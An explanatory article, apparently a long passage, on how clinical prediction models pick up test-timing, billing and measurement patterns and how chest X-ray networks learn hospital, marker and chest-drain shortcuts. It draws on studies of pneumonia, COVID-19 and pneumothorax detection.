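In the whole cohort, 95.0% of patients were alive three years later. Survival was 92.9% among the 227,505 patients who had a white blood cell count during the year and about 96.1% among those who had none, so the odds of death were almost twice as high for patients who had the test. They were older on average, which accounts for part of the gap. After adjustment for age, sex and race, but without using the test results, their odds of death were still 1.45 times as high.

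Survival also varied with the test result. It was 94.3% for patients with a normal count, 86.7% for those with a low count and 87.9% for those with a high count. But Agniel and colleagues compared normal counts taken at unusual times with abnormal counts taken at ordinary times, and showed that timing can matter more than the result.

| Comparison | Normal count at the first time | Low count at the second time | High count at the second time |
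|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am against 4 pm | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday against Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day since the last count against at least a year | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The percentages are three-year survival rates. Patients with an abnormally low count after at least a year without one had a higher survival rate than the cohort as a whole. The models adjust for age, sex and race, but these rates do not, so differences between the patients probably explain part of each contrast.

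Agniel and colleagues explain the first row by saying that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. But hospitals typically draw blood for laboratory tests in the early morning, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues, 2024). A 4 am count may therefore show only that the patient was in hospital during a routine blood draw, not that anyone was worried about them at that hour. Agniel and colleagues checked part of this by separating inpatients from other patients, which explained some of the link between hour and survival, but not all of it.

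The record rarely shows which explanation applies to a given patient, because it includes the time of an order but not the reason for it. The reason matters for a model that has to work in other hospitals. If a hospital moved its routine blood draws from 4 am to 6 am, a 4 am test would mean something different even if the patients were the same. Some of the signal may also be biological, since body temperature, blood pressure and various substances in the blood follow daily rhythms. Agniel and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate these rhythms from the effects of hospital routine.

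### Timing against results

For 233 of the 272 tests, having had the test was associated with survival, whatever the result. Having the test was associated with lower survival for 211 of them, and some of the strongest associations were for blood gas tests, which doctors use when a patient's breathing or circulation is in trouble. It was associated with higher survival for the other 22, including cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. The researchers used a strict significance threshold to allow for the many comparisons, but with so many patients a weak association can still pass it.

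The researchers could build models from two consecutive measurements for 210 tests. For 36 of these, neither timing nor results predicted survival better than age, sex and race did. Timing predicted survival better than results for 118 (68%) of the other 174, including white blood cells, creatinine (a measure of kidney function), sodium and potassium. Results were the better predictor for lactate, haemoglobin and troponin. For 127 of the 210 tests, a model combining timing and results predicted survival better than either one alone, so the two usually provide different information.

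The figure of 118 counts every test for which timing predicted survival better than the result, however small the difference. It also depends heavily on the interval between repeat tests, which was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, compared with 56 for the result and 47 for the hour. In the models with only one measurement, which have no interval, the result was the best predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour for 104. Timing had its clearest advantage among patients who had received the same test before.

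The three-year outcome might also have favoured timing, but it cannot be the main reason timing predicted better than test results. A white blood cell count can change within days, so one taken at random is a weak predictor of death three years later, whereas frequent testing is a sign of long-term illness. When the researchers repeated the analysis for readmission within 30 days, timing was still the better predictor for 56 of 70 tests, although readmission also depends partly on hospital routines.

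### What the Boston models were for

Agniel and colleagues kept their models simple so they could compare test results and test timing on equal terms. Each model used one kind of test and left out diagnoses, drugs and smoking history. They did not report how accurately a complete model could predict survival. Even where timing predicted survival better than the result did, the result might still be more useful in a model that also includes the patient's diagnoses.

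Nobody deployed the models or tested them at a third hospital. The two Boston hospitals shared a data registry, and the study pooled their patients, so it does not show whether a 4 am test meant the same thing at both. The researchers write that such a survival model "might only be useful at the two hospitals" they studied. They add that anyone who uses variables like test timing should update the model as practice changes. Their own data were more than ten years old when the paper appeared.

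They nonetheless argue for using timing. A white blood cell count is itself a proxy for bacterial infection, which doctors use because it is quicker than growing a culture. The hour of a test can likewise be a proxy for what a doctor saw on examination but did not record. On this view, an analyst who ignores the timing of a test may also misread its result.

Most of the uses they propose are outside direct patient care. A researcher with insurance claims, which show that a test took place but not its result, could guess which results were abnormal from how soon doctors repeated the test. Insurers could improve estimates of cost or life expectancy, and policymakers could look for overuse of tests. They reasonably caution against treating test timing as a cause of survival, since no clinician would delay a blood test to improve a patient's chances.

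*Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) treats measurement frequency as a confounder. It covers 297,861 participants in All of Us, a large US research programme, of whom 11.1% developed functional impairment. Albumin, a blood protein, was missing for 32.1% of those who declined and 51.4% of those who did not. From these figures, about 15% of people with an albumin result declined, against 7% of people without one. Treating measurement frequency as a confounder makes sense if the aim is to learn how albumin relates to decline, but the twofold difference is still useful for forecasting as long as doctors keep ordering albumin tests for the same kinds of people.

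### Models built from clinicians' actions

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, whose billing-record model reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, separate data that a clinician creates by a decision, such as a non-routine test order, from data that come from the patient's body or from routine. This distinction helps with the 4 am problem. For example, the result of a troponin test always belongs to the second group, but the order belongs to the first only if somebody chose to make it.

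Their billing data do not show whether an order was routine, though the researchers suggest that the model can infer this from how common each pattern of charges is. The charges cover drugs and procedures as well as tests, so the results measure the value of care records in general rather than laboratory timing specifically. The data also lack a reliable order of events within each day.

The model's AUROC was 0.71 for readmission within 30 days and 0.82 for a long stay, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 for the published model with full records. Part of that performance came from demographic and admission details, such as whether the admission was an emergency, since simpler models with only these details already achieved most of the full-record model's performance.

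Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also trained a model only on patients with heart attacks and tested it on heart-attack stays from 2018. It predicted these patients' outcomes better than the general model, which was trained on far more patients. They suggest that the same action can mean different things in different contexts. When the diagnosis is known and has an established standard of care, a departure from the usual orders is informative, whereas among all patients the model has to infer what the doctor was thinking.

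The test patients came from the same 973 hospitals as the training patients, so the study did not measure performance at a new hospital. The researchers argue, however, that doctors' differing habits could explain why models need retraining when they are moved to another hospital. They propose their scores as a baseline that any model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should exceed.

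### How much testing patterns contribute

Recent studies have measured the contribution of testing patterns more directly, by building one model from the patterns and another from the results on the same patients. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* for 23,426 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They divided the first five days of each stay into 12-hour blocks and predicted death within the next 12 hours. The pattern model used how often staff had recorded each vital sign and laboratory test, and for how many hours vital signs were missing, but none of the measured values.

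A model using only the measurement patterns had an AUROC of 0.76. A model using the readings and the patients' baseline characteristics reached 0.85, and adding the patterns raised this only to 0.86. The patterns can be predictive alone yet add little because they overlap with the readings. For example, a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing has abnormal readings and is also checked by a nurse every few minutes.

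Shi and colleagues also found that, after adjustment for severity and other characteristics, White patients had an average of 11.70 temperature measurements in the first 24 hours and Black patients had 9.65. A model that treats frequent measurement as a sign of danger could therefore rate a Black patient as safer than an equally ill White patient. Shi and colleagues did not test whether their models made this error.

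Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) tried to keep testing patterns out of their model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*. They trained a transformer (a neural network suited to sequences) on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at one Munich hospital. The model used 10 to 30 days of results to predict which of 162 complications would newly appear in a patient's record within about two years.

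The researchers used only 39 routine measurements and averaged repeats from the same day, because a same-day repeat usually reflects an acute worry. A second model filled in every missing value, so the predictor's input did not show which tests a doctor had ordered at a visit, but it still included the number and spacing of the days with measurements.

They then tested a model that used only the counts and the time span. Its mean AUROC across complications was 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. When they scrambled which measurement went into which input, so that a sodium value might replace an albumin value, the AUROC fell to 0.57. The scrambling did not change the overall intensity of testing, and Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the values of particular measurements more than on the intensity of monitoring.

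That is a reasonable reading of the 0.57, but the model that scored 0.649 had no blood values and still achieved well over half of the full model's margin above chance, even after the team had removed most traces of doctors' choices. Scrambling may also understate how much the full model uses the counts, because it adds misleading values as well as removing useful ones. Retraining the model with measurement days equally frequent for every patient would give a clearer answer.

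| Study | Outcome | Patterns or actions without results | Model with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 (different hospitals and patients) |
| Shi and colleagues | Death in intensive care within 12 hours | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Lübberstedt and colleagues | Complications within two years, mean | 0.649 | 0.734 |

The AUROCs in different rows are not comparable, because the patients, outcomes and inputs all differ. The model in the first row also took demographic and admission details as inputs.

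Blood tests shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the work-up that leads to it, so the Munich team also excluded complications recorded within 90 days of the last measurement, much as the sepsis study used the first order as a cutoff. The AUROC for death barely changed, from 0.697 to 0.696, while the AUROC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. The researchers point out that the loss of leaked information does not explain all of this drop, because infections develop within days, and predicting one at least three months ahead is a different task.

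### Testing patterns at another hospital

An invented example shows what can go wrong when a model is moved to another hospital. At the first hospital, doctors measure cholesterol only when they are concerned about a patient's heart. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the test and 40 of those have a heart attack, while 16 of the 800 without the test do. A model whose only input is whether the test exists predicts a risk of 20% for tested patients and 2% for untested patients. Its AUROC is 0.77.

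A second hospital gives everyone the test on admission. Its patients are identical to the first hospital's, and 56 in 1,000 will have a heart attack, but the model gives every patient a risk of 20%. The AUROC is 0.5 because all patients have the same score, and the predicted risk is more than three times the actual rate.

*Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* shows the same dependence with synthetic data. A model with indicators for missing values performs well only if measurements are missing for the same reasons in use as in development. The paper adds that doctors may go on ordering tests as before if software calculates the score out of sight, but may change their ordering if a printed score chart shows them that a cholesterol test counts towards the risk. This complicates the advice to model timing openly, since openness about the inputs could alter the behaviour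 that makes them predictive.

In *Generalization in Clinical Prediction Models*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2021) predicted when patients would start vasopressors (drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure), using three patient cohorts from two academic hospitals in different regions. They fitted logistic regressions with two classes of input. The first was vital signs and laboratory results, and the second was variables for how recently measurements were taken, which the paper's subtitle calls a "blessing and curse". Separating the two lets a researcher check whether each class still predicts well at a different hospital.

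Most studies that test a model at new hospitals do not separate the effect of testing patterns from other causes of lost accuracy. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies, found that AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 at new hospitals, with individual changes ranging from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. Lübberstedt and colleagues ran their Munich model unchanged on two US collections and found mean AUROCs of 0.626 and 0.618, against 0.734 in Munich, though the sets of complications were not the same. The model transferred best for kidney disease and diabetes, while its AUROC for bacterial infection fell from 0.66 to 0.56 in one collection. The researchers suspect that differences in how the countries code diagnoses played a part, but could not separate these from differences between the patients. They did not report testing the counts-only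 model on the US data, so it is unknown how much of the loss comes from testing patterns.

Testing habits can also affect which patients a validation includes. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* tested a score for patients with sepsis, calculated from each patient's available laboratory tests. At the second hospital, the main analysis excluded 394 of 722 eligible patients, 379 of them because they had too few of the required tests. The remaining patients were sicker and more likely to die. The score separated survivors from non-survivors encouragingly well, but the analysis covered only patients whom doctors had tested thoroughly and included just 85 deaths or other outcome events.

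Even testing a model on later patients from the same hospital would reveal some changes in how tests are ordered, but researchers often skip this step. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of ten studies of children in intensive care, recommends including indicators for missing tests because they typically improve predictions. It also warns that a model's performance can depend as much on ordering behaviour as on physiology. None of the ten studies trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones.

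## Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital

Hospital records store the time of a blood test separately from its result, so researchers can build one model from each. A chest X-ray combines information about the patient with information about how the image was made. It shows the patient's lungs, but its brightness, edges and corner lettering also depend on the machine, the technician who positioned the patient and the software that stored the file. Researchers have shown in experiments on stored images that a model can tell which hospital took an X-ray, and that this can raise its score for detecting disease.

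### From pixels to a score

Most of these models are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer of the network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the products. For example, a filter three pixels square with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row gives 3 where a black area (0) meets a white area (1) on its right, and 0 where the brightness is even. This filter therefore marks vertical edges. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps. After many layers, the filters respond to larger patterns, such as a rib, a hazy patch or a letter. The network then averages each final map over the whole image, multiplies the averages by weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability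 with the same formula as the Epic Sepsis Model.

Training adjusts all of these weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Training doesn't specify which parts of the image the network should use, and because the network averages over the whole image, a letter in a corner can raise the score just as a shadow in a lung can.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether neural networks trained at one hospital system work at another. They rebuilt the CheXNet model and used 158,323 frontal X-rays, split by patient, from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care.

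| Source | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Some of the gap in pneumonia prevalence between Mount Sinai and the others is real. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The labels also differ. Each team derived them from radiologists' reports, but the program that Zech and colleagues used for Mount Sinai counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech's team believes that either factor could produce a large difference in prevalence, but could not separate their effects.

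### A ranking that ignores the image

A model could rank the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone, placing every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using anything visible in the lungs.

Call the share of pneumonia cases in the high group s, and the share of other images in the high group f. If we pick one pneumonia case and one other image at random, the ranking is right when the case comes from Mount Sinai and the other image from NIH, which happens with probability s(1 − f). If both come from the same hospital, the result is a tie, which counts as half. Adding these up gives

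AUROC = s(1 − f) + ½[sf + (1 − s)(1 − f)] = (1 + s − f) ÷ 2

Mount Sinai has 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia cases (91.5%) and 27,881 of the 138,648 other images (20.1%). Ranking images only by whether they came from Mount Sinai therefore gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) ÷ 2, or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues ranked the images in their test set, a fifth of the patients, the same way and obtained 0.861. They added this check only after outside reviewers had seen the analysis.

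None of the trained networks reached an AUROC of 0.861 within any single hospital. The table gives each network's AUROC on each set of test images.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. If each pooled image with pneumonia is paired with each one without, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH in about 73% of the pairs, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have ranked at least about 98% of these pairs correctly.

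This ability would not help a doctor at Mount Sinai, because all of her patients are there. She needs the network to distinguish those who have pneumonia from those who don't. At that task, the network trained on both hospitals (0.805) was barely better than the one trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.802), although it had far more training images.

A network can have a high AUROC on pooled images without having learned to use the hospital in its predictions. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that NIH images rarely show pneumonia, yet its AUROC was 0.862 on the pooled set, higher than at either hospital alone. It probably gave Mount Sinai's images higher scores because those patients were sicker, or because the images looked different for other reasons. Pooling the test images raises the AUROC of any network that does this.

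### Results at other hospitals

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between a network's score on held-out images from its own hospitals and its score somewhere new. In three of them, the score was significantly lower at the new hospital:

- The NIH network fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai.
- The Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH.
- The network trained on both fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana.

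The other two comparisons showed no significant fall. At Indiana, the NIH network scored 0.725 (P = 0.58) and the Mount Sinai network 0.756 (P = 0.27). Both networks scored lower than at the hospitals where they were trained, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network at Indiana is 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with either a serious loss or a gain. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of cases may have hidden some falls.

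The third fall, from 0.931 to 0.815, is the largest, but the network trained on both hospitals seems to have recognised pneumonia about as well at Indiana as anywhere else. It scored 0.815 there, compared with 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, and its estimate at Indiana was higher than that of either single-hospital network. The 0.931 came from a test set that combined two hospitals with very different prevalences, and that advantage disappeared at Indiana. A buyer who had seen only the 0.931 would still have been misled, because no single hospital could have obtained it.

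For a hypothetical screening programme, Zech and colleagues set the threshold for each test set so that the network caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. The network trained on images from two hospitals then correctly cleared 71% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test set from those hospitals. At Indiana, which supplied no training images, it cleared 23%. Of the Indiana images it flagged, 1.3% showed pneumonia, slightly more than the 1.0% among all Indiana images, which is the rate expected from flagging at random.

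### Telling the hospitals apart

The researchers trained a separate network only to identify the hospital from the X-ray. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%).

One clue to the hospital was the small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the field to mark the patient's left or right side, because hospitals use different tokens. But the network could also identify the hospital without it. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into grids of 49 regions. On average, 36 regions per image were each enough on their own for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and the lowest count for any image was 21. Cropping out the token would therefore probably leave the hospital recognisable. The researchers suggest that the network detected differences in how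 hospitals take, process and compress images, but they could not say which of these mattered.

Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward images from its emergency department images without error, apparently helped by the different scanners in the two places. Training and using a model at one hospital does not remove the problem if departments there have different rates of disease.

A network's ability to identify the hospital shows that the X-rays contain this information, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. The near-perfect ranking of pairs from different hospitals suggests that they did, but sicker patients at Mount Sinai would also have made those pairs easier to rank. Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia.

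### Changing prevalence at each hospital

The researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how many of those cases came from each hospital. They trained a network on each set and tested it on held-out patients from the same set and on the Indiana images.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
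|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The third column shows the result of the formula for a hospital-only ranking on each set. In the first row, Mount Sinai has 990 of the 1,000 cases and 9,010 of the 19,000 other patients, which gives (1 + 0.990 − 0.474) ÷ 2, or 0.76.

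When both hospitals had the same prevalence, knowing the hospital did not help prediction, and the network scored almost the same at Indiana (0.732) as on patients from its training hospitals (0.739). As the prevalences moved apart, the score at the training hospitals rose to 0.899 and the score at Indiana fell. This is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The images came from the same two hospitals each time, and the total number of cases was the same, so neither can explain the rise.

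It is less certain whether the shortcut also made the networks worse at finding pneumonia. All four unbalanced networks scored lower at Indiana than the balanced one, as one would expect if they had relied more on features of the hospital and less on the lungs. But these estimates rest on the same 39 cases. The confidence interval for the worst network (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the interval for the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819), and the significance tests compared each network's own two scores, not different networks' scores at Indiana. The unbalanced sets also had less varied examples of pneumonia. In the first row, only 10 of the 1,000 cases came from NIH, and a network might also do worse elsewhere because it learned pneumonia almost entirely from one hospital's patients.

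### COVID-19 models

In 2020, many research teams trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Few hospitals had published images of the new disease, so teams often took their positive images from one public collection and their negative images from an older one that contained no COVID-19 cases.

This is an extreme version of the imbalance that Zech and colleagues created. If every positive image comes from source A and every negative image from source B, then s = 1 and f = 0, and ranking by source gives an AUROC of (1 + 1 − 0) ÷ 2 = 1. A network that recognises the source gets a perfect score without learning anything about the disease. Joseph Janizek, who studied the problem, calls this worst-case confounding in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). He adds that methods for weakening the link between source and disease fail when that link is perfect,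 because any change that hides the source from the network also removes what separates the two classes.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint that later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, trained networks in the way the published COVID-19 studies had. They used two datasets:

- **Dataset I** followed the common recipe. The 408 images for COVID-19 came from GitHub-COVID, a collection that volunteers had assembled from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative images were the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues used.
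- **Dataset II** was meant to be fairer. Both its 1,596 positive images and its 96,270 negative images came from the region of Valencia in Spain, and one research team had published them. But the positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital, in different years.

They tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset, and then on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUROCs, with the standard deviation across repeated training runs:

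| Trained on | Held-out images, same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 ± 0.006 | 0.76 ± 0.04 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 ± 0.003 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |

The Allen School article describes the accuracy as reduced by half, but only the first network's margin over chance fell by about that much. Its score dropped from 0.99 to 0.76, where chance is 0.5. The second network lost about 60% of its margin, although its images came from a single region and DeGrave and colleagues had expected that dataset to contain fewer shortcuts.

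The researchers checked several other explanations for the loss in performance. A simpler network and a logistic regression lost as much as the original network, so the size of the model did not explain it. The definition of a positive case might also have differed, because journal images tend to show obvious disease, while in Valencia a positive laboratory test was enough even if the lungs looked normal. When the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the loss remained.

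### The cues the networks used

To see what the networks relied on, the researchers used heat maps of influential pixels and a second kind of network that redraws negative images to resemble positive ones, and positive images to resemble negative ones. The redrawing changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also changed left and right markers, written annotations and image borders. The heat maps highlighted similar features, including arrows that appeared only in the GitHub-COVID images, presumably because the journals' authors had drawn them to point out the disease.

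DeGrave and colleagues then edited images directly. In one pair, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's score, in log-odds (the z of the logistic formula), rose from −13.86 to −0.01. This raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to about 50%, although the marker has nothing to do with the patient's illness. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%, so the network did not rely on the marker alone. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. Only 4 of these swaps raised the negative image's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more.

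Another edit tested the effect of the patient's position. The shoulders tended to appear at the very top of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners raised the network's log-odds of COVID-19 from −11.24 to −4.77. This made the estimated odds several hundred times higher, though the network still classed the patient as negative.

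These edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps because each one changes a single feature, so its effect can be measured. But the large effects come from a few images used as illustrations, and they don't show how much of a network's overall AUROC came from markers or from position.

### Shortcuts that survive an external test

A shortcut can also work at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from both familiar and new hospitals. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that predicts the disease from sex will score above chance at each. External validation would then overstate how well the network detects signs of the disease in the lungs.

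The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of it disappeared at the new hospitals and that some of the rest probably came from shared shortcuts. They measured the drop but not how much the shared shortcuts contributed, so "minority" is an inference.

The direction of the X-ray beam was associated with COVID-19 in one dataset and with its absence in another. The standard chest X-ray passes from back to front, but staff often X-ray very sick patients from front to back because they cannot stand at the machine. In the Valencia data, 58.1% of the positive images were front-to-back, against 4.7% of the negative ones, so ranking the images by beam direction alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77. In Dataset I, the relation was reversed: 26% of the GitHub-COVID images were front-to-back, against 40% of the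 NIH images. A network that relied only on the association in the Valencia data would score about 0.43 on Dataset I, which is worse than chance. This may be part of the reason the Valencia networks fell as far as 0.70, although DeGrave and colleagues did not test it.

### How common the problem was

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. Their search of papers and preprints from January to early October 2020 found 2,212 studies, of which 62 passed their quality checks. They judged that none of the models had potential clinical use.

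In the 2020 preprint of their review, Roberts and colleagues found that 47 of the 61 studies had only internal validation, so a network that recognised the source of an image would have passed every test its developers ran. Another study claimed an external test but had used images that were also in its training data. Such mistakes were easier to make because people had merged older public collections into new ones and redistributed them under new names. A team could train on one of these "Frankenstein datasets", as Roberts and colleagues call them, and test on another without realising that they overlapped.

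Sixteen of the studies used a collection of pneumonia X-rays as their comparison group, often without mentioning that all the patients were between one and five years old. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a network could score well by telling children from adults, which is far easier than telling one lung infection from another. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) also suggests that some published networks may have used age as a stand-in for the disease, since a network can learn to judge lung size.

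Roberts and colleagues also describe an ablation in which Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from X-rays and trained networks on what was left. The networks identified which collection an image came from with AUROCs between 0.92 and nearly 1, and predicted COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

The review shows that the published scores could not rule out that these models relied on the source of the image, but it does not show that all of them did. Roberts and colleagues rejected the models for a range of reasons, including small samples and poor documentation, and many of the studies used private hospital data that may not have had this flaw.

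A dataset from a single source gives some idea of how hard the real task is. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to detect COVID-19 on X-rays from 9,860 patients at one institution. The AUROC was 0.76 on held-out patients, compared with the 0.99 that DeGrave and colleagues obtained with mixed sources. It was 0.67 on a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution, collected over a longer period. The studies used different patients, so the comparison is loose, but 0.99 seems much less realistic for this disease in light of these results.

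### Clinical use and newer networks

These models probably did little direct harm. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that it was safe to assume clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals are wary of liability. Several hospitals installed COVID-Net, one of the published models, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. The Epic Sepsis Model's record in everyday use gives more reason for concern.

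Newer or larger networks would not necessarily avoid the shortcut. DeGrave and Janizek, who trained hundreds of networks, told Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that architecture made little difference, while better data made a great deal. If a more capable network were trained on the same pooled images, the source of an image would still be an almost perfect predictor, and the network might detect it more easily. This is inferred from how training works. The experiments used networks of ordinary size for their time and did not measure how strongly today's much larger imaging models respond to the hospital.

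DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative images. This would prevent the worst case, in which the source completely determines the label, but the pneumonia study shows that it is not enough. Mount Sinai and NIH each supplied positive and negative images, but in such different proportions that the shortcut remained. It stopped helping the model predict pneumonia only when Zech and colleagues gave the two hospitals the same prevalence.

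## Treatment marks and equipment visible in medical images

Equalizing disease prevalence across hospitals does not remove clues that differ between patients at the same hospital. Sick patients receive tubes, metal plates and urgent scans, all of which can affect an image. If an archive includes images taken after diagnosis, a network can score well by finding patients whom doctors have already diagnosed or treated.

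A hypothetical patient arrives at an emergency department at 9 a.m. with chest pain, and an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. At 10 a.m. a doctor puts a tube into the chest to let the air out. Staff take another X-ray at 11 a.m. to check the tube's position, and a third the next morning. The radiologist mentions the collapse in all three reports, so a program that extracts labels from reports marks all three images as positive. Only the 9 a.m. image shows the collapse before treatment, when a doctor still needed to find it.

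The chest tube is a process feature, and it is label leakage if the model is meant to find collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed. An antibiotic order also leaks the label in a sepsis model, but an engineer can delete the order's column, while the tube is part of the image.

Marks like this may inflate a network's test score, because the network may be recognizing a diagnosis that doctors had already made. The network may also fail wherever staff have different habits.

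### Chest drains

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and it can be life-threatening. Doctors may just monitor a small one, but they often treat a larger one with a chest drain, the kind of tube in the example.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a rebuilt version of CheXNet that Zech had trained on the NIH chest X-rays. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. He then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them.

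A pneumothorax detection model had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without. At 50% specificity, it detected 99% of the cases with drains and 85% of those without. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that one label covers unrecognised groups of patients for whom the model performs differently.

They also report a positive predictive value of 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.60 for cases without, but this gap is harder to interpret. According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), drain labels were not available for the NIH images without pneumothorax, so both figures presumably count the same false alarms. Because there were four times as many cases with drains as without, a model that detected both groups equally well would still have had values of 0.90 and 0.69. Much of the gap would therefore exist even without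 a difference in detection.

### A high average with poor detection of untreated patients

Suppose a test set has ten patients with pneumothorax, eight of whom have a drain, and ten without pneumothorax. A network scores all eight patients with drains higher than all ten without pneumothorax. It cannot recognise a pneumothorax when there is no drain, so it ranks the other two patients with pneumothorax at chance, each above only five of the ten without it.

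Pairing each of the 10 cases with each of the 10 healthy patients gives 100 pairs. The patients with drains score higher than the healthy patient in all 80 of their pairs, and the untreated patients do so in 10 of their 20. The AUROC is therefore 90/100 = 0.90, although it is only 0.5 for untreated patients. A threshold just above the highest healthy score would catch eight of the ten cases without any false alarms, but both missed patients would be untreated.

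When the same healthy patients serve as the comparison for both groups, the general rule is:

overall AUROC = (share with drains × AUROC with drains) + (share without drains × AUROC without drains)

The overall score therefore depends on how many patients in the test set had already received treatment.

| Share of pneumothorax patients with a drain | Overall AUROC of the same network |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.90 |
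| 50% | 0.75 |
| 0% | 0.50 |

The last row gives the result an emergency department would get from using the network on new arrivals. The published NIH figures don't quite follow the rule, because with 80% of cases having drains, 0.94 and 0.77 should average to 0.91, not 0.87. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the sizes of the two groups or the comparison images may not be exactly as described.

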